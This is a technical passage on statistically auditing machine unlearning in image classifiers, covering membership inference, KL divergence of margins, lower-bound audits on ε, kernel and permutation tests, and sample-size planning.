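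The competition chose a separate rule for each image because images differ in difficulty. Most earlier evaluations of unlearning instead applied one rule to every example, using a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an example was in the training data.

Using the same cut-off for every image is a weak test because images vary in difficulty. Suppose an easy image has a typical rescaled confidence of 5 after retraining and 6 after unlearning, while a hard one has −1 and 0. If the values for each image have a standard deviation of 0.3, a cut-off of 5.5 correctly identifies the unlearned models about 95% of the time for the easy image, and −0.5 does the same for the hard one. But neither cut-off works for the other image. Over thousands of images of varying difficulty, a shared cut-off mostly separates easy images from hard ones and does little better than guessing whether a model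 was unlearned or retrained.

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. From each classifier they deleted 40 random sets of 200 images from a single class, one set at a time, which gave 10,240 unlearned models from only 256 training runs. They used half of these models to build the attack and the other half to test it.

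For each image, the attack uses 128 models that trained on the image and then unlearned it, and 128 that never trained on it. It fits a Gaussian to the rescaled confidences in each group. For a new model, it computes the likelihood of the model's confidence under both Gaussians and chooses the group with the higher likelihood. If the Gaussians are correct, this is the Neyman-Pearson test from the section on generative models, applied to one image at a time.

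Before any unlearning, this per-example attack and the best attack with a common rule were both right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After unlearning with either of the two strongest methods, the common rule's accuracy fell below 55%, but the per-example attack was more accurate. Testing with the common rule alone therefore made deletion look nearly perfect and overstated the protection. Hayes and colleagues also found that these two methods made more than half of the remaining training examples easier to identify than before, which a test of only the forget set would miss.

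An average accuracy of 55% would be weak reassurance even from a good attack, because an attack that identifies one example in ten with certainty and guesses on the rest also averages 55%. If unlearning satisfies the guarantee with δ = 0, an attack's accuracy is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so an average of 55% implies only that ε is at least 0.2. For the tenth of the examples that the attack identifies with certainty, no finite ε satisfies this bound.

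These experiments compare unlearned models with other unlearned models, not with ones that were only retrained. A deletion method that turned every model into a random guesser would pass, because a model's output on an image wouldn't depend on whether the image had been in the training set. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues point this out in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) and propose a measure that such a method would fail.

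### KL divergence of margins

Georgiev and colleagues' measure, KL divergence of margins (KLoM), again compares unlearned models directly with retrained ones. A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class. For each image, they collect the margins from 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models and estimate the KL divergence of the retrained margins from the unlearned ones.

Suppose the retrained margins are Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If the unlearned margins have the same standard deviation but a mean of 3, the divergence is 0.5. If their mean is also 2 but their standard deviation is 0.5, the divergence is 0.81. A random guesser has a much lower margin than a retrained model on most images, so its divergence is large.

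Georgiev and colleagues compute KLoM for images in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set, and report the average and the 95th percentile. This measures damage to other images in the same units as a failure to delete. But the 95th percentile doesn't reflect how large the errors are on the worst 5% of images, and, as described earlier, a rare but revealing outcome barely changes the KL divergence. They chose KL divergence because it is much easier to estimate than the worst-case ratio in the (ε, δ) guarantee. They note that a related measure, the Rényi divergence, can be converted into an (ε, δ) bound.

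KLoM is also slightly above zero when deletion is perfect. If the tester fits a Gaussian to each set of 100 margins, sampling error alone produces an average KLoM of about 0.02 and a 95th percentile of about 0.06. Other estimators have different baselines, so the useful reference is again the KLoM between two groups of retrained models.

On this measure, many existing methods did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. This seems to be mainly because they raise the loss on deleted examples with no way to determine when to stop. In a plain-language summary of the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues discuss deleting the Harry Potter books from a language model. A model never trained on the books could still predict an ordinary sentence such as "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". The loss on each deleted example should therefore rise only to the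 level it would have after retraining. Different examples reach that level at different times, so no single stopping point suits all of them.

Georgiev and colleagues instead predict each output of a retrained model from the estimated influence of every training example, and fine-tune the original model to match the predictions. The resulting models scored close to retrained ones on KLoM. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because the fine-tuning targets nearly the same quantity that KLoM measures. The reported compute also leaves out the preparation, which involves training thousands of models for the most accurate version. They treat this as one-time work to be spread over many deletion requests.

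### Audits that give a lower bound

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test claims about ε without using any retrained models. They divide a pool of candidate images into m batches. In each run, they add a random half of the batches to the training data, leave the other half out, train a model and then delete the added batches from it. An auditor who knows the method, the initial weights and the order of the training data examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches it had been trained on. The auditor may abstain on some batches.

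If the unlearning satisfies the guarantee with δ = 0, every possible unlearned model is within ε of the same retrained model, so any two of them are within 2ε of each other. This limits how often the auditor can be right. With six batches there are 20 ways to choose three, and the probability of naming the right three is at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

This is 5% for ε = 0 and 28% for ε = 1. If an auditor is right more often than a claimed ε allows, by more than chance can explain, the claim is refuted. Sarmasarkar and colleagues report a lower bound on ε, below which they can reject every value with 95% confidence. They fit the auditor's Gaussians on one set of runs and score its guesses on another, which the guarantee on the bound requires.

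They audited methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, and also tested some of the methods on Shakespeare's plays. For the figures below, the CIFAR-100 forget set was a random sample.

| Method | Proof that applies to this use | Lower bound on ε, CIFAR-100 | Lower bound on ε, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping, which shrinks the weights and adds noise | Yes | About 0 | – |
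| Rewind-to-delete, which resumes from an earlier checkpoint and adds noise | Yes | Small | – |
| Hessian-based correction | No, only for convex losses | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | No | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | No | 81.5 | 16.06 |

The Hessian-based method had the highest bound in the table, even though it comes with a proof. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. A developer who relied on the proof without checking this assumption would have certified a deletion that failed badly.

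These values are far above the limit of about 5 for a single image because each audit without a valid proof covers 4,500 images. The auditor commits to 3,000 guesses per run, and small traces of many images add up. By the published formula, a bound of 80 corresponds to getting about 66% of the guesses right, and 142.5 to about 71%, compared with 50% for random guessing. These methods therefore leave a detectable trace of the forget set as a whole, but the auditor is wrong about many individual images.

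The separation between methods with and without proofs is also less clear than the table suggests, because the audits differed. For the methods with proofs, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used only six batches of 750 images. With the 100 runs they used for model clipping, even an auditor who was right every time could show only that ε is at least 3.2. (They give a maximum of 4.00 for ten runs, but this matches the formula's bound on 2ε, which corresponds to a bound of 2 on ε.) The choice of batches can greatly change the result. For gradient ascent, the bound reached 90 with single-image batches but never exceeded 1.29 with nine batches of 500. They chose large batches for the noisy methods because smaller ones gave the auditor almost no signal. In a version of model clipping with too little noise for the proof to apply, the bound right after the first unlearning step was 0.112 with batches of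 750 and 0.007 with batches of 100. This supports their choice, but the numbers in the table still aren't directly comparable.

Inaccurate models can also have low bounds. The rewind-to-delete proof requires a form of training that produced an original model with only about 4% accuracy, which had learned too little to reveal much. As more noise was added to the Hessian-based method, its bound fell from 142.5 to 28.5 and then to 0.20, while its test accuracy fell from 51% to 42% and then to 19%.

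The bound also assumes δ = 0, whereas the proofs for the noisy methods allow a small positive δ. Gaussian noise can't satisfy the guarantee with δ = 0 for any finite ε unless the deletion was already exact, so a positive bound doesn't strictly refute a claim with positive δ. A more direct argument, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues don't use, would allow for δ. A retrained model has seen none of the candidate images, so guesses based on it are right only by chance. If such guesses reach a given score with probability p₀, guesses based on the unlearned model can reach it with probability at most e^ε · p₀ + δ. For a score of 71% on 3,000 guesses, p₀ is about e^(−285). An auditor who reached this score in half of all runs would therefore refute any ε up to about 280, even with δ = 0.1.

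An audit's lower bound on ε can disprove a claimed guarantee but cannot prove one, however strong the auditor. The model-clipping audit gave a bound of about 0 even when the proof allowed an ε as large as 100,000. This could mean that the deletion was far better than the proof guaranteed, or that the auditor was too weak to detect what remained of the deleted data. To see how much a bound can underestimate ε, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a simple linear regression that deletes data by adding noise to the weights. They fitted Gaussians to the weights of 50 unlearned and 50 retrained models, then drew 200,000 test points from the Gaussians instead of training more models. The bound was 0.39 when the proof guaranteed an ε of at most 1, and 2.5 when it guaranteed at most 10. In each case, the true ε could lie anywhere between the bound and the guarantee, and only a better proof or a stronger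 attack could narrow the range.

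## Kernel tests, tolerances and comparison with the original model

The competition score and KLoM evaluate one image at a time, so they can miss a trace of the deleted data that appears only when a model's outputs on several images are considered together. A kernel test compares whole sets of outputs at once. It can also allow a tolerance ε or include the original model in the comparison, but either extension changes what passing the test means.

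### Kernels and maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two observations are. The Gaussian kernel, which Ribero and colleagues use, is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²)

The kernel equals 1 when the observations x and y are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls. The observations can be single numbers or long lists of outputs, since the kernel depends only on the distance between them.

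The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity within two groups with the similarity between them:

MMD² = (average k within group 1) + (average k within group 2) − 2 · (average k between the groups)

If both groups come from the same distribution, members of different groups are on average as similar as members of the same group, and the MMD is zero. The MMD is also the largest difference between the two groups' averages of any function that is smooth enough, as measured by the kernel. The function that gives this difference is called the witness function.

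For the eight diagnostic models from the first section, with γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.76 among the four retrained losses, 0.60 among the four unlearned losses and 0.51 between the groups, so MMD² is about 0.35.

### The permutation test

To get a p-value, the engineer can compute MMD² for all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight losses "unlearned". Eight of the 70 give a value at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 8/70, or 0.11. The KS test gave 0.23 for the same losses. MMD uses the distances between the losses as well as their order, which helped here but won't always.

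This permutation test works with any statistic. If the two kinds of model come from the same distribution, all 70 labellings are equally likely, as in the KS example, so the observed statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the 70, apart from ties. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% whether there are four models or 5,000, and the tester needs no large-sample formula.

With 500 models on each side there are too many labellings to list, so the tester draws B random shuffles and computes

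p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The 1 counts the true labelling. *Two-Sample Testing with a Graph-Based Total Variation Integral Probability Metric* (2024) states that the guarantee survives random sampling of the shuffles if the true labelling is among them. The tester has to recompute the statistic hundreds or thousands of times. *Cheap Permutation Testing* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2025) reduces this computation by grouping the observations into bins and shuffling only the bins.

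A permutation test requires all models to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If an engineer makes ten unlearned models from each original model, those ten resemble one another, and shuffling them individually can give too many false alarms.

### Estimating an f-divergence from two groups of models

MMD is only one way to measure a difference. Ribero and colleagues built permutation tests for f-divergences, starting from a formula that avoids computing densities directly. For distributions P and Q,

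D_f = maximum over functions g of [average of g(x) over P − average of f*(g(x)) over Q]

where f* is a second function that depends only on f. The best g is the slope of f at the density ratio r(x) = p(x)/q(x), so anyone who can estimate r can estimate every f-divergence.

| Divergence | Best g(x) | f*(g(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 + log r(x) | r(x) |
| Chi-squared | 2(r(x) − 1) | r(x)² − 1 |
| Hockey-stick | 1 if r(x) ≥ e^ε, otherwise 0 | e^ε · g(x) |

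The test has three steps:

1. Split each group of models in half, and use the first halves to estimate r with a kernel method. A penalty λ pulls the estimate towards 1 and keeps it smooth.
2. On the second halves, compute the two averages in the formula. Repeat with P and Q exchanged, because most f-divergences aren't symmetric, and keep the larger result.
3. Shuffle all the labels, repeat the first two steps for each shuffle, and compute the permutation p-value.

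This ratio comes from the outputs of the models being compared, whereas Kong and Alfeld's comes from the training data. Using separate halves also makes the statistic conservative. A badly estimated ratio gives a g that isn't optimal, so on average the statistic underestimates the divergence and never overestimates it. A simpler method, which puts the estimated ratio straight into the definition of the divergence, lacks this protection and had much lower power in Ribero and colleagues' experiments.

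The tester still has to choose γ and λ. Ribero and colleagues try five bandwidths and six penalties and combine the 30 results with a smooth version of the maximum. They repeat this for every shuffle, so trying many settings doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. Ribero (2026) writes in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that this removes the need for sample splitting. That is true only for choosing the settings, because the theorems still assume separate samples for the ratio and the averages.

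Those theorems also give a bound on power. Let N be the smaller number of models used to estimate the ratio and Ñ the smaller number used for the averages. The test reaches any chosen power once the true divergence exceeds a constant times

N^(−(θ−1)/(2(θ+1))) + Ñ^(−1/2)

The constant also depends on the significance level and the chosen power. The number θ, between 1 and 2, describes how smooth the difference between the distributions is, as measured by the kernel. In the smoothest case, θ = 2, the first term is N^(−1/6), so halving the smallest difference the bound covers takes 64 times as many models. At θ = 1.5, it takes 1,024 times as many.

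The bound depends on assumptions that a tester can't easily check. The density ratio has to be smooth. For KL and chi-squared, it must also stay between two positive limits, which excludes two Gaussians with different means. For the hockey-stick divergence, the estimated ratios must not cluster at the cut-off e^ε. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so a tester can't use it to calculate how many models to train. It does show that, under these assumptions, power approaches 100% as the samples grow. The actual requirement may be much lower than the bound implies, and Ribero names tighter bounds as future work.

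### Which differences each statistic detects

Ribero and colleagues compared the statistics on synthetic data with known differences. For the chi-squared and KL tests, they mostly used regularised divergences, whose definitions include the smoothness penalty.

One benchmark compares a uniform distribution with a version that has smooth ripples added, using 500 samples from each. MMD detected the ripples best, and regularised chi-squared came close. A second benchmark imitates a search for a new particle by adding a small bump to a decaying exponential distribution. With 1,000 samples and a very narrow bump, regularised chi-squared had the highest power of the individual statistics. MMD usually missed the smaller bumps because a few extra points in one place barely change an average over the whole distribution.

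Further tests used 5,000 samples from each side, bumps of different sizes and a significance level of 2.3%. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which each test rejected.

| Bump centre and width | Bump's share of the data | MMD | Regularised chi-squared | Regularised KL | Hockey-stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 0.16 | 4.3% | 62% | 11% | 32% | 25% |
| 4.0, 0.01 | 0.3% | 3% | 22% | 33% | 2% |
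| 4.0, 0.16 | 0.9% | 3% | 19% | 42% | 3% |
| 4.0, 0.64 | 0.6% | 3% | 4% | 47% | 3% |
| 6.4, 0.16 | 0.5% | 4% | 32% | 54% | 3% |

MMD was best at detecting the largest bump, where data were plentiful. Regularised KL was best at detecting the four small bumps, for which MMD and the hockey-stick test rejected barely more often than with no bump. A model that reproduces a deleted record in one run out of 200 would differ from a retrained model in a way similar to a small bump, so passing the MMD or hockey-stick test is weak evidence against rare memorisation.

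When the tester doesn't know what kind of trace to expect, combining several statistics is safer than picking one. Ribero and colleagues' combined test runs all of them at a stricter significance level, set with extra shuffles to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. On the ripples, it performed almost as well as the best single statistic. They recommend the hockey-stick test only where the question involves ε.

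### Tolerances above zero

The hockey-stick divergence at a given ε is the smallest δ that satisfies one of the two (ε, δ) inequalities. In the photograph example, the error rate is 50% after retraining and 40% after unlearning, so the divergence of the retrained from the unlearned distribution is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 at ε = 0 and 0.5 − 1.105 · 0.4 = 0.058 at ε = 0.1.

Ribero and colleagues' null hypothesis requires the divergence to be exactly zero in both directions. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gives a formula for the divergence between two Gaussians. If their means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.040 at ε = 0 and 0.009 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.5 it is below one in ten million, but not zero. The null hypothesis is therefore false for these Gaussians at every ε, although no feasible experiment could detect this at ε = 0.5. A tester who wants a practically meaningful tolerance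 should also choose a positive δ.

The calibration is a more serious problem. Shuffling the labels simulates two identical distributions. This is right at ε = 0, but at ε = 0.1 the null hypothesis also includes slightly different distributions. The theorem that Ribero and colleagues cite for false-alarm control covers only identical distributions, and their algorithm shuffles in the same way for every divergence.

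Shuffling models between the two groups can make a test reject an acceptable deletion far more often than the intended 5%. Suppose retrained models misclassify the photograph in 50% of runs and unlearned models in 45.2%. The ratio is exactly e^0.1, so the deletion is just within the tolerance. An engineer has 500 models of each kind and computes the retrained share minus 1.105 times the unlearned share. This statistic averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. After shuffling, both groups misclassify the photograph about 47.6% of the time, so the statistic averages −0.05. Only 5% of shuffles give more than about 0.005, so the test uses that value as its threshold. The real statistic exceeds it, and the test wrongly rejects the deletion, about 45% of the time. Collecting more data makes this error slightly more common. With 1,000 models of each kind and negative values set to zero,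 the rate is about 50%.

Statisticians have long known that permutation tests of a narrower claim than identical distributions, such as equal means, can have the wrong false-alarm rate even in large samples when the distributions differ in other ways (*Randomization Inference*, 2024). The hockey-stick divergence ignores differences below what Ribero calls a "safety budget", but a permutation test based on it can still flag a difference within that budget.

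Two methods from differential privacy avoid this fault, and both apply to unlearning because the (ε, δ) inequalities have the same form. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a library for auditing privacy claims, trains a classifier to separate the two groups, then uses fresh samples to compute a lower confidence bound on the hockey-stick divergence. The test rejects only if this bound exceeds δ. This keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit for every pair of distributions inside the tolerance, but the test loses power. With 1,000 fresh samples in total and 95% confidence, the simplest version of the bound subtracts 0.081 from the estimate, so the test would usually miss the photograph's divergence of 0.058.

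Ribero and colleagues' test found far more violations than *DP-Auditorium* did. For one faulty privacy algorithm, it rejected in 99.5% of trials with 5,000 samples, compared with 1% for *DP-Auditorium*. But all six algorithms tested broke the privacy guarantee, so the comparison doesn't show how often either test raises false alarms on algorithms that keep it. Some of the advantage of Ribero and colleagues' test may come from its looser calibration.

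González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, work with MMD instead. They prove that, for a kernel with values between 0 and 1, the guarantee implies

MMD ≤ √2 · (1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε))

With δ = 0, the limit is 0.071 for ε = 0.1 and 0.65 for ε = 1. Their test works like a series of bets against the claim that the MMD is within this limit. The tester starts with a stake of 1. After each new pair of outputs, x from one group and y from the other, the tester multiplies the stake by

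1 + λ · (g(x) − g(y) − limit)

Here λ is the size of the bet, and g is an estimate of the witness function from earlier pairs. If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the stake after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches 20. This would suit unlearning, where each pair requires two training runs. González and colleagues found privacy violations with a few hundred samples where earlier methods needed about 50,000.

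An MMD above the limit refutes the guarantee, but the guarantee can also fail when the MMD is below the limit. Suppose 1% of unlearned models reproduce a deleted record, no retrained model ever does, and the two kinds of model are otherwise identically distributed. Then the guarantee with δ = 0 fails for every ε, yet the MMD is at most 0.014.

### Rejection of properly retrained models

Ribero and colleagues tested unlearning on a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with a forget set of ten randomly chosen images. They produced ten groups of 500 models for each method, represented each model by ten numbers, and compared each group with models retrained by the standard recipe of ten passes through the data in batches of 128.

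Four of the methods were simplified versions of approximate unlearning. The other two were the altered retraining recipes, one with five passes and the other with batches of 256. The table gives the number of rejections in ten runs.

| Method | Regularised chi-squared, ε = 0 | Regularised KL, ε = 0 | MMD, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
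| Pruning | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Random labels | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Retraining with five passes | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Retraining with batches of 256 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

At ε = 0, three of the four tests rejected approximately unlearned models as often as properly retrained ones. Ribero calls the rejections of retrained models false positives, but they are false only as evidence about the deleted data. The tests detected a real difference, because changing the training recipe changes the distribution of models.

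Regularised KL probably looks more lenient only because it had little power. Ribero and colleagues suggest that the statistic was hard to optimise in ten dimensions, or that the log ratio was unstable. A developer who ran only this test would have concluded that pruning matched retraining, but three other tests on the same models rejected that conclusion every time.

Each figure comes from only ten runs. By the exact binomial interval, ten rejections out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and none out of ten with a rate as high as 31%. The difference between four rejections for the larger batches and one for pruning could easily be chance. The faulty calibration at ε = 0.1 could also produce four rejections in ten by itself, even if the larger batches kept the models within the tolerance. The ten rejections out of ten for the five-pass models are much harder to explain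 by chance or faulty calibration.

The table has no row for the usual control, a second set of models retrained by the standard recipe. It also has no row for the original model. Without the original model's row, we can't tell how large the effect of deleting ten images is compared with the effect of changing the batch size.

### The three-sample test

Ribero and colleagues' answer to these rejections is to include the original model. Write U for the unlearned models, R for the retrained ones and O for the original ones. The null hypothesis is that unlearning worked, in the sense that

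MMD(U, R) ≤ MMD(U, O)

The test comes from earlier work on choosing between generative models. It estimates both squared distances from m models of each kind and computes

z = [MMD²(U, R) − MMD²(U, O)] / √((v₁ + v₂ − 2c)/m)

where v₁/m and v₂/m are the approximate variances of the two estimates and c/m is their covariance, which isn't zero because both use the same unlearned models. For large samples, the p-value is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds z. Anyone implementing the test should check the scaling, because the published p-value formula has no m although the theorem above it does. If the variances are those in the theorem, leaving out m makes z about 22 times too small with 500 models, and the test would pass almost anything.

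The test rejected fine-tuning, pruning and selective synaptic dampening in all ten runs. It never rejected random labels or either of the two kinds of retrained model that had caused the trouble. The model retrained with fewer passes was probably an easy case, because less training usually makes a model less confident in its training labels, which moves it away from the original model on the deleted images. Retraining with 20 passes would be a harder check. It could make the model more confident on all images and so bring it closer to the original, which could cause a valid retrained model to fail the test.

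The results for pruning and dampening look odd beside the previous table. At ε = 0.1, the hockey-stick test found no significant difference from retraining in nine runs out of ten, yet the three-sample test found both methods closer to the original model than to the retrained one in every run. Both results can be true if the original and retrained models were already close together. If the pruned models were within ε = 0.1 of the retrained ones, the MMD between them would be at most 0.071. The pruned models' MMD from the original would be smaller still, so the original and retrained models could be at most 0.14 apart on a scale that runs to 1.41. Deleting ten images from a training set of tens of thousands may not change these outputs much, in which case the three-sample test is detecting a very small difference.

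A pass is harder to interpret than a failure because, as noted earlier, the null hypothesis can be true even when almost half of the deleted data's influence remains. In that case, training more models would only confirm the pass. With few models, the test would probably also pass a method that left slightly more than half of the influence.

A model ruined by unlearning can also pass the three-sample test. If its outputs have almost no similarity to those of the retrained or original models, the between-group terms in both squared distances are close to zero, and the comparison depends only on how similar the retrained models are to each other and how similar the original models are to each other. The original models all trained on the deleted images, so their outputs on those images may well vary less. If the average similarity is 0.71 among original models and 0.45 among retrained ones,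 MMD²(U, R) is smaller than MMD²(U, O) by 0.26, and the ruined model passes easily. This probably doesn't explain the result for random labels, because the hockey-stick test at ε = 0.1 never distinguished those models from retrained ones, but a tester who ran only the three-sample test couldn't rule it out.

Reporting the distances themselves would reveal both problems. If a model kept almost half of the influence, its MMD(U, R) would be roughly half as large as MMD(O, R), and a ruined model's would be much larger. *AI Engram* (2026) does roughly this with centred kernel alignment, a measure of similarity between networks. It plots each unlearned model's similarity to the retrained model against its similarity to the original, and uses the similarity between models retrained with different seeds as a realistic upper limit.

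Ribero and colleagues also describe a null hypothesis that might suit unlearning better, namely that some training procedure, run on the retain set, produces models with the same distribution as the unlearned ones. Properly retrained models would then pass whatever batch size was used to train them. They call a practical test of this hypothesis an open problem. The set of procedures would also need limits, because a procedure that ignored the data and always returned the original weights would make the hypothesis true for a model that had forgotten nothing.

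A valid test already exists for a short list of recipes fixed in advance. The tester compares the unlearned models with those from each recipe at the 5% level, and rejects only if every comparison rejects. If the unlearned models match one of the recipes, that comparison rejects at most 5% of the time, so the whole test does too. Each added recipe requires another few hundred retrained models and makes the test more likely to miss a real trace, because the unlearned models pass if they match any one recipe.

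## Choosing sample sizes and accounting for noise

A tester with too few models will pass almost any deletion method, and a tester with enough models will reject almost any approximate one. The sample size should therefore follow from a decision about which differences matter, made before anyone sees the results. A workable plan has four steps:

1. Name the smallest difference between unlearned and retrained models that would matter in practice.
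2. Choose the error rates. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a difference of that size, which means a power of 80%.
3. Compute the sample size that gives these rates.
4. Check the result by simulation, using groups of retrained models.

The usual error rates don't suit deletion well. At 80% power, one in five methods that leave a trace just large enough to matter will pass. A tester who cares more about the people in the forget set than about the developer may want 95% power, which takes about two-thirds more observations.

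### Sample size for a shift in the average

The simplest case is a shift in the average. Suppose the unlearned and retrained values have the same spread, and their averages differ by μ standard deviations. With n independent values on each side, the difference between the sample averages has a standard error of √(2/n). A two-sided 5% test rejects when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a power of 80%, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that cut-off, so

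μ = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(2/n)

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / μ²

This gives about 1,570 values per side for μ = 0.1 and 63 for μ = 0.5. Halving the smallest difference that matters quadruples the required sample size.

The KS test needs more. For two Gaussians μ standard deviations apart, the largest gap between the true curves is at the midpoint and equals 0.040 for μ = 0.1. The test rejects when the largest observed gap exceeds 1.358·√(2/n), and the observed gap at the midpoint has a standard deviation of about 0.5·√(2/n). If the midpoint alone had to produce the rejection, the sample size would be

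n = 2 · (1.358 + 0.84 · 0.5)² / D²

where D is the true gap. That is about 3,980 for μ = 0.1 and 162 for μ = 0.5. These figures are too high, because the largest gap in a sample is often somewhere other than the midpoint. A numerical calculation that allows for the whole curve gives about 2,100 and 90, or roughly a third more than the comparison of averages needs.

What the tester gets in return is sensitivity to differences that leave the average alone.

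| Difference between unlearned and retrained values | Comparison of averages, n per side | KS test, n per side |
|---|---|---|
| Averages 0.1 standard deviations apart | 1,570 | 2,100 |
| Averages 0.5 standard deviations apart | 63 | 90 |
| Same average, half the spread | No sample is large enough | Under 215 |
| 5% of unlearned values below every retrained value | Depends on how far below | 1,350 |

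The last row describes a deletion method that fails badly in one run out of 20. Neither test suits it well. A tester who expects this kind of failure can fix a cut-off below the range of retrained values and count how many unlearned values fall under it. If six unlearned values and no retrained values fall under the cut-off, the difference is significant at the 5% level, and about 160 models per side give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. So the tester needs to specify the shape of the smallest difference that matters, as well as its size. The sample sizes given earlier for the LR and ASC statistics are worked out in the same way, with the density ratio in place of the shift.

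### Checking the plan on retrained models

The formula needs the standard deviation, which usually comes from a pilot. An estimate from twenty retrained models has a typical error of about 16%, so the computed sample size could easily be off by a third. The formula also assumes independent values and large samples.

To check the false-alarm rate, the tester draws two groups of the planned size, both made up of retrained models, runs the whole test, and repeats. If the true rate is 5%, the rate measured over 200 repeats will usually fall between about 2% and 8%. With 1,000 repeats, the range narrows to roughly 3.6% to 6.4%.

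Few testers can retrain thousands of models, but they can train one pool and split it at random many times. This is worth doing because it catches programming errors and inaccurate p-value formulas. It won't reveal dependence between the models, such as a shared seed that should have varied, because a permutation test rejects at most about 5% of random splits of any pool, whatever is wrong with the pool. To detect that dependence, the tester needs at least a few pairs of groups from entirely separate training runs.

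The tester can also use the same pool to check power. They shift one of the two groups by the smallest difference that matters and count how often the test rejects. For a more realistic check, they can replace, say, 10% of the values in one group with values from original models. This imitates a deletion method that does nothing in one run out of ten, and the tester doesn't have to guess the shape of the difference.

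### Noise between training runs

Since μ is the difference divided by the noise, the noise affects the required sample size as much as the difference does. Suppose a clinic decides that a drop of 0.2 in the loss on a deleted record would matter. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4, then μ is 0.5 and 63 models per side are enough. If the standard deviation is 0.8, detecting the same drop takes about 250 per side.

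In the seed experiments described earlier, Lanyon and colleagues computed how many training seeds an evaluator needs for a 95% confidence interval two percentage points wide. For accuracy on a deleted class, the method that trains a model to imitate an incompetent teacher on the forget set needed an average of 12 original models, with four unlearning runs from each. Deterministic selective synaptic dampening needed an average of about 1,750 original models. These numbers vary widely between classes and datasets, and the interval relies on a Gaussian approximation that is poor for accuracies near 0% or 100%. The difference between the methods is still large enough to rule out a standard number of seeds that suits every method.

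They also show how to divide a fixed budget. The best number of unlearning runs per original model is

J = √( (σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) · (cost of training / cost of unlearning) )

rounded up, where the cost of unlearning includes evaluation. If the two variances are equal and training takes 20 times as long, J is 5. If the method is deterministic, one run per original model is enough, and the whole budget should go into more original models. A tester who uses several runs per original model then has to treat those runs as a cluster, for example by averaging them first.

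### Noise that deletion methods add on purpose

Certified deletion methods usually approximate the retrained weights with an update that takes little compute, then add random noise to hide the remaining error. The guarantee compares the result to retrained weights with the same kind of noise added. Let Δ be the distance between the two sets of weights before noise is added, and σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each weight.

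Pandey and colleagues use the fact that telling these two noisy models apart is exactly as hard as telling a Gaussian with mean 0 from one with mean Δ/σ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The number of weights doesn't matter. Only the direction from one set of weights to the other carries any information, and in every other direction the two distributions are identical. So the earlier formula applies with μ = Δ/σ:

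n = 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

With Δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, the tester needs about 390 noisy models per side. Doubling σ to 0.2 quadruples this to about 1,570. The developer needs little computation to produce these models, because it only has to add fresh noise to the same two sets of weights.

An auditor who doesn't know the direction in advance has to test for a shift in any direction among the p weights, which takes roughly 7√p/μ² models per side when p is large. With a million weights and μ = 0.1, that is about 700,000 models, compared with 1,570 when the direction is known. Testing a low-dimensional statistic, such as the loss on a deleted record, avoids this increase, but the statistic usually captures only part of the shift.

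When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a linear regression, their lower bound on ε fell from 2.5 to 0.20 as the noise parameter σ rose from 0.070 to 0.629.

How much noise a method needs depends on what it has to hide. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, show that for ε below 1 the following amount is sufficient:

σ = (largest possible Δ / ε) · √(2·log(1.25/δ))

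Many methods take the largest possible Δ from differential privacy, where it covers every possible dataset. Heinzler and colleagues point out that unlearning compares two models with the same retain set, so the maximum only needs to cover data that someone might have added to this retain set and then deleted. This maximum can be far smaller.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives a σ 9.7 times the largest possible Δ. If the actual Δ is that large, about 1,470 noisy models per side are enough to reject exact equality, even though the method satisfies its guarantee. If σ was set for a worst case 20 times larger than the actual Δ, the tester would need 400 times as many models. The result of an equality test therefore depends mostly on how much noise the developer added relative to the actual Δ.

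### Gaussian certification in high dimensions

The result that Pandey and colleagues published in 2025 concerns models with about as many weights as training examples, where many earlier proofs break down. Their method takes one Newton step, a correction that uses the slope and curvature of the loss on the retain set, and then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

σ = (C/ε) · √( k³ / (λνN) )

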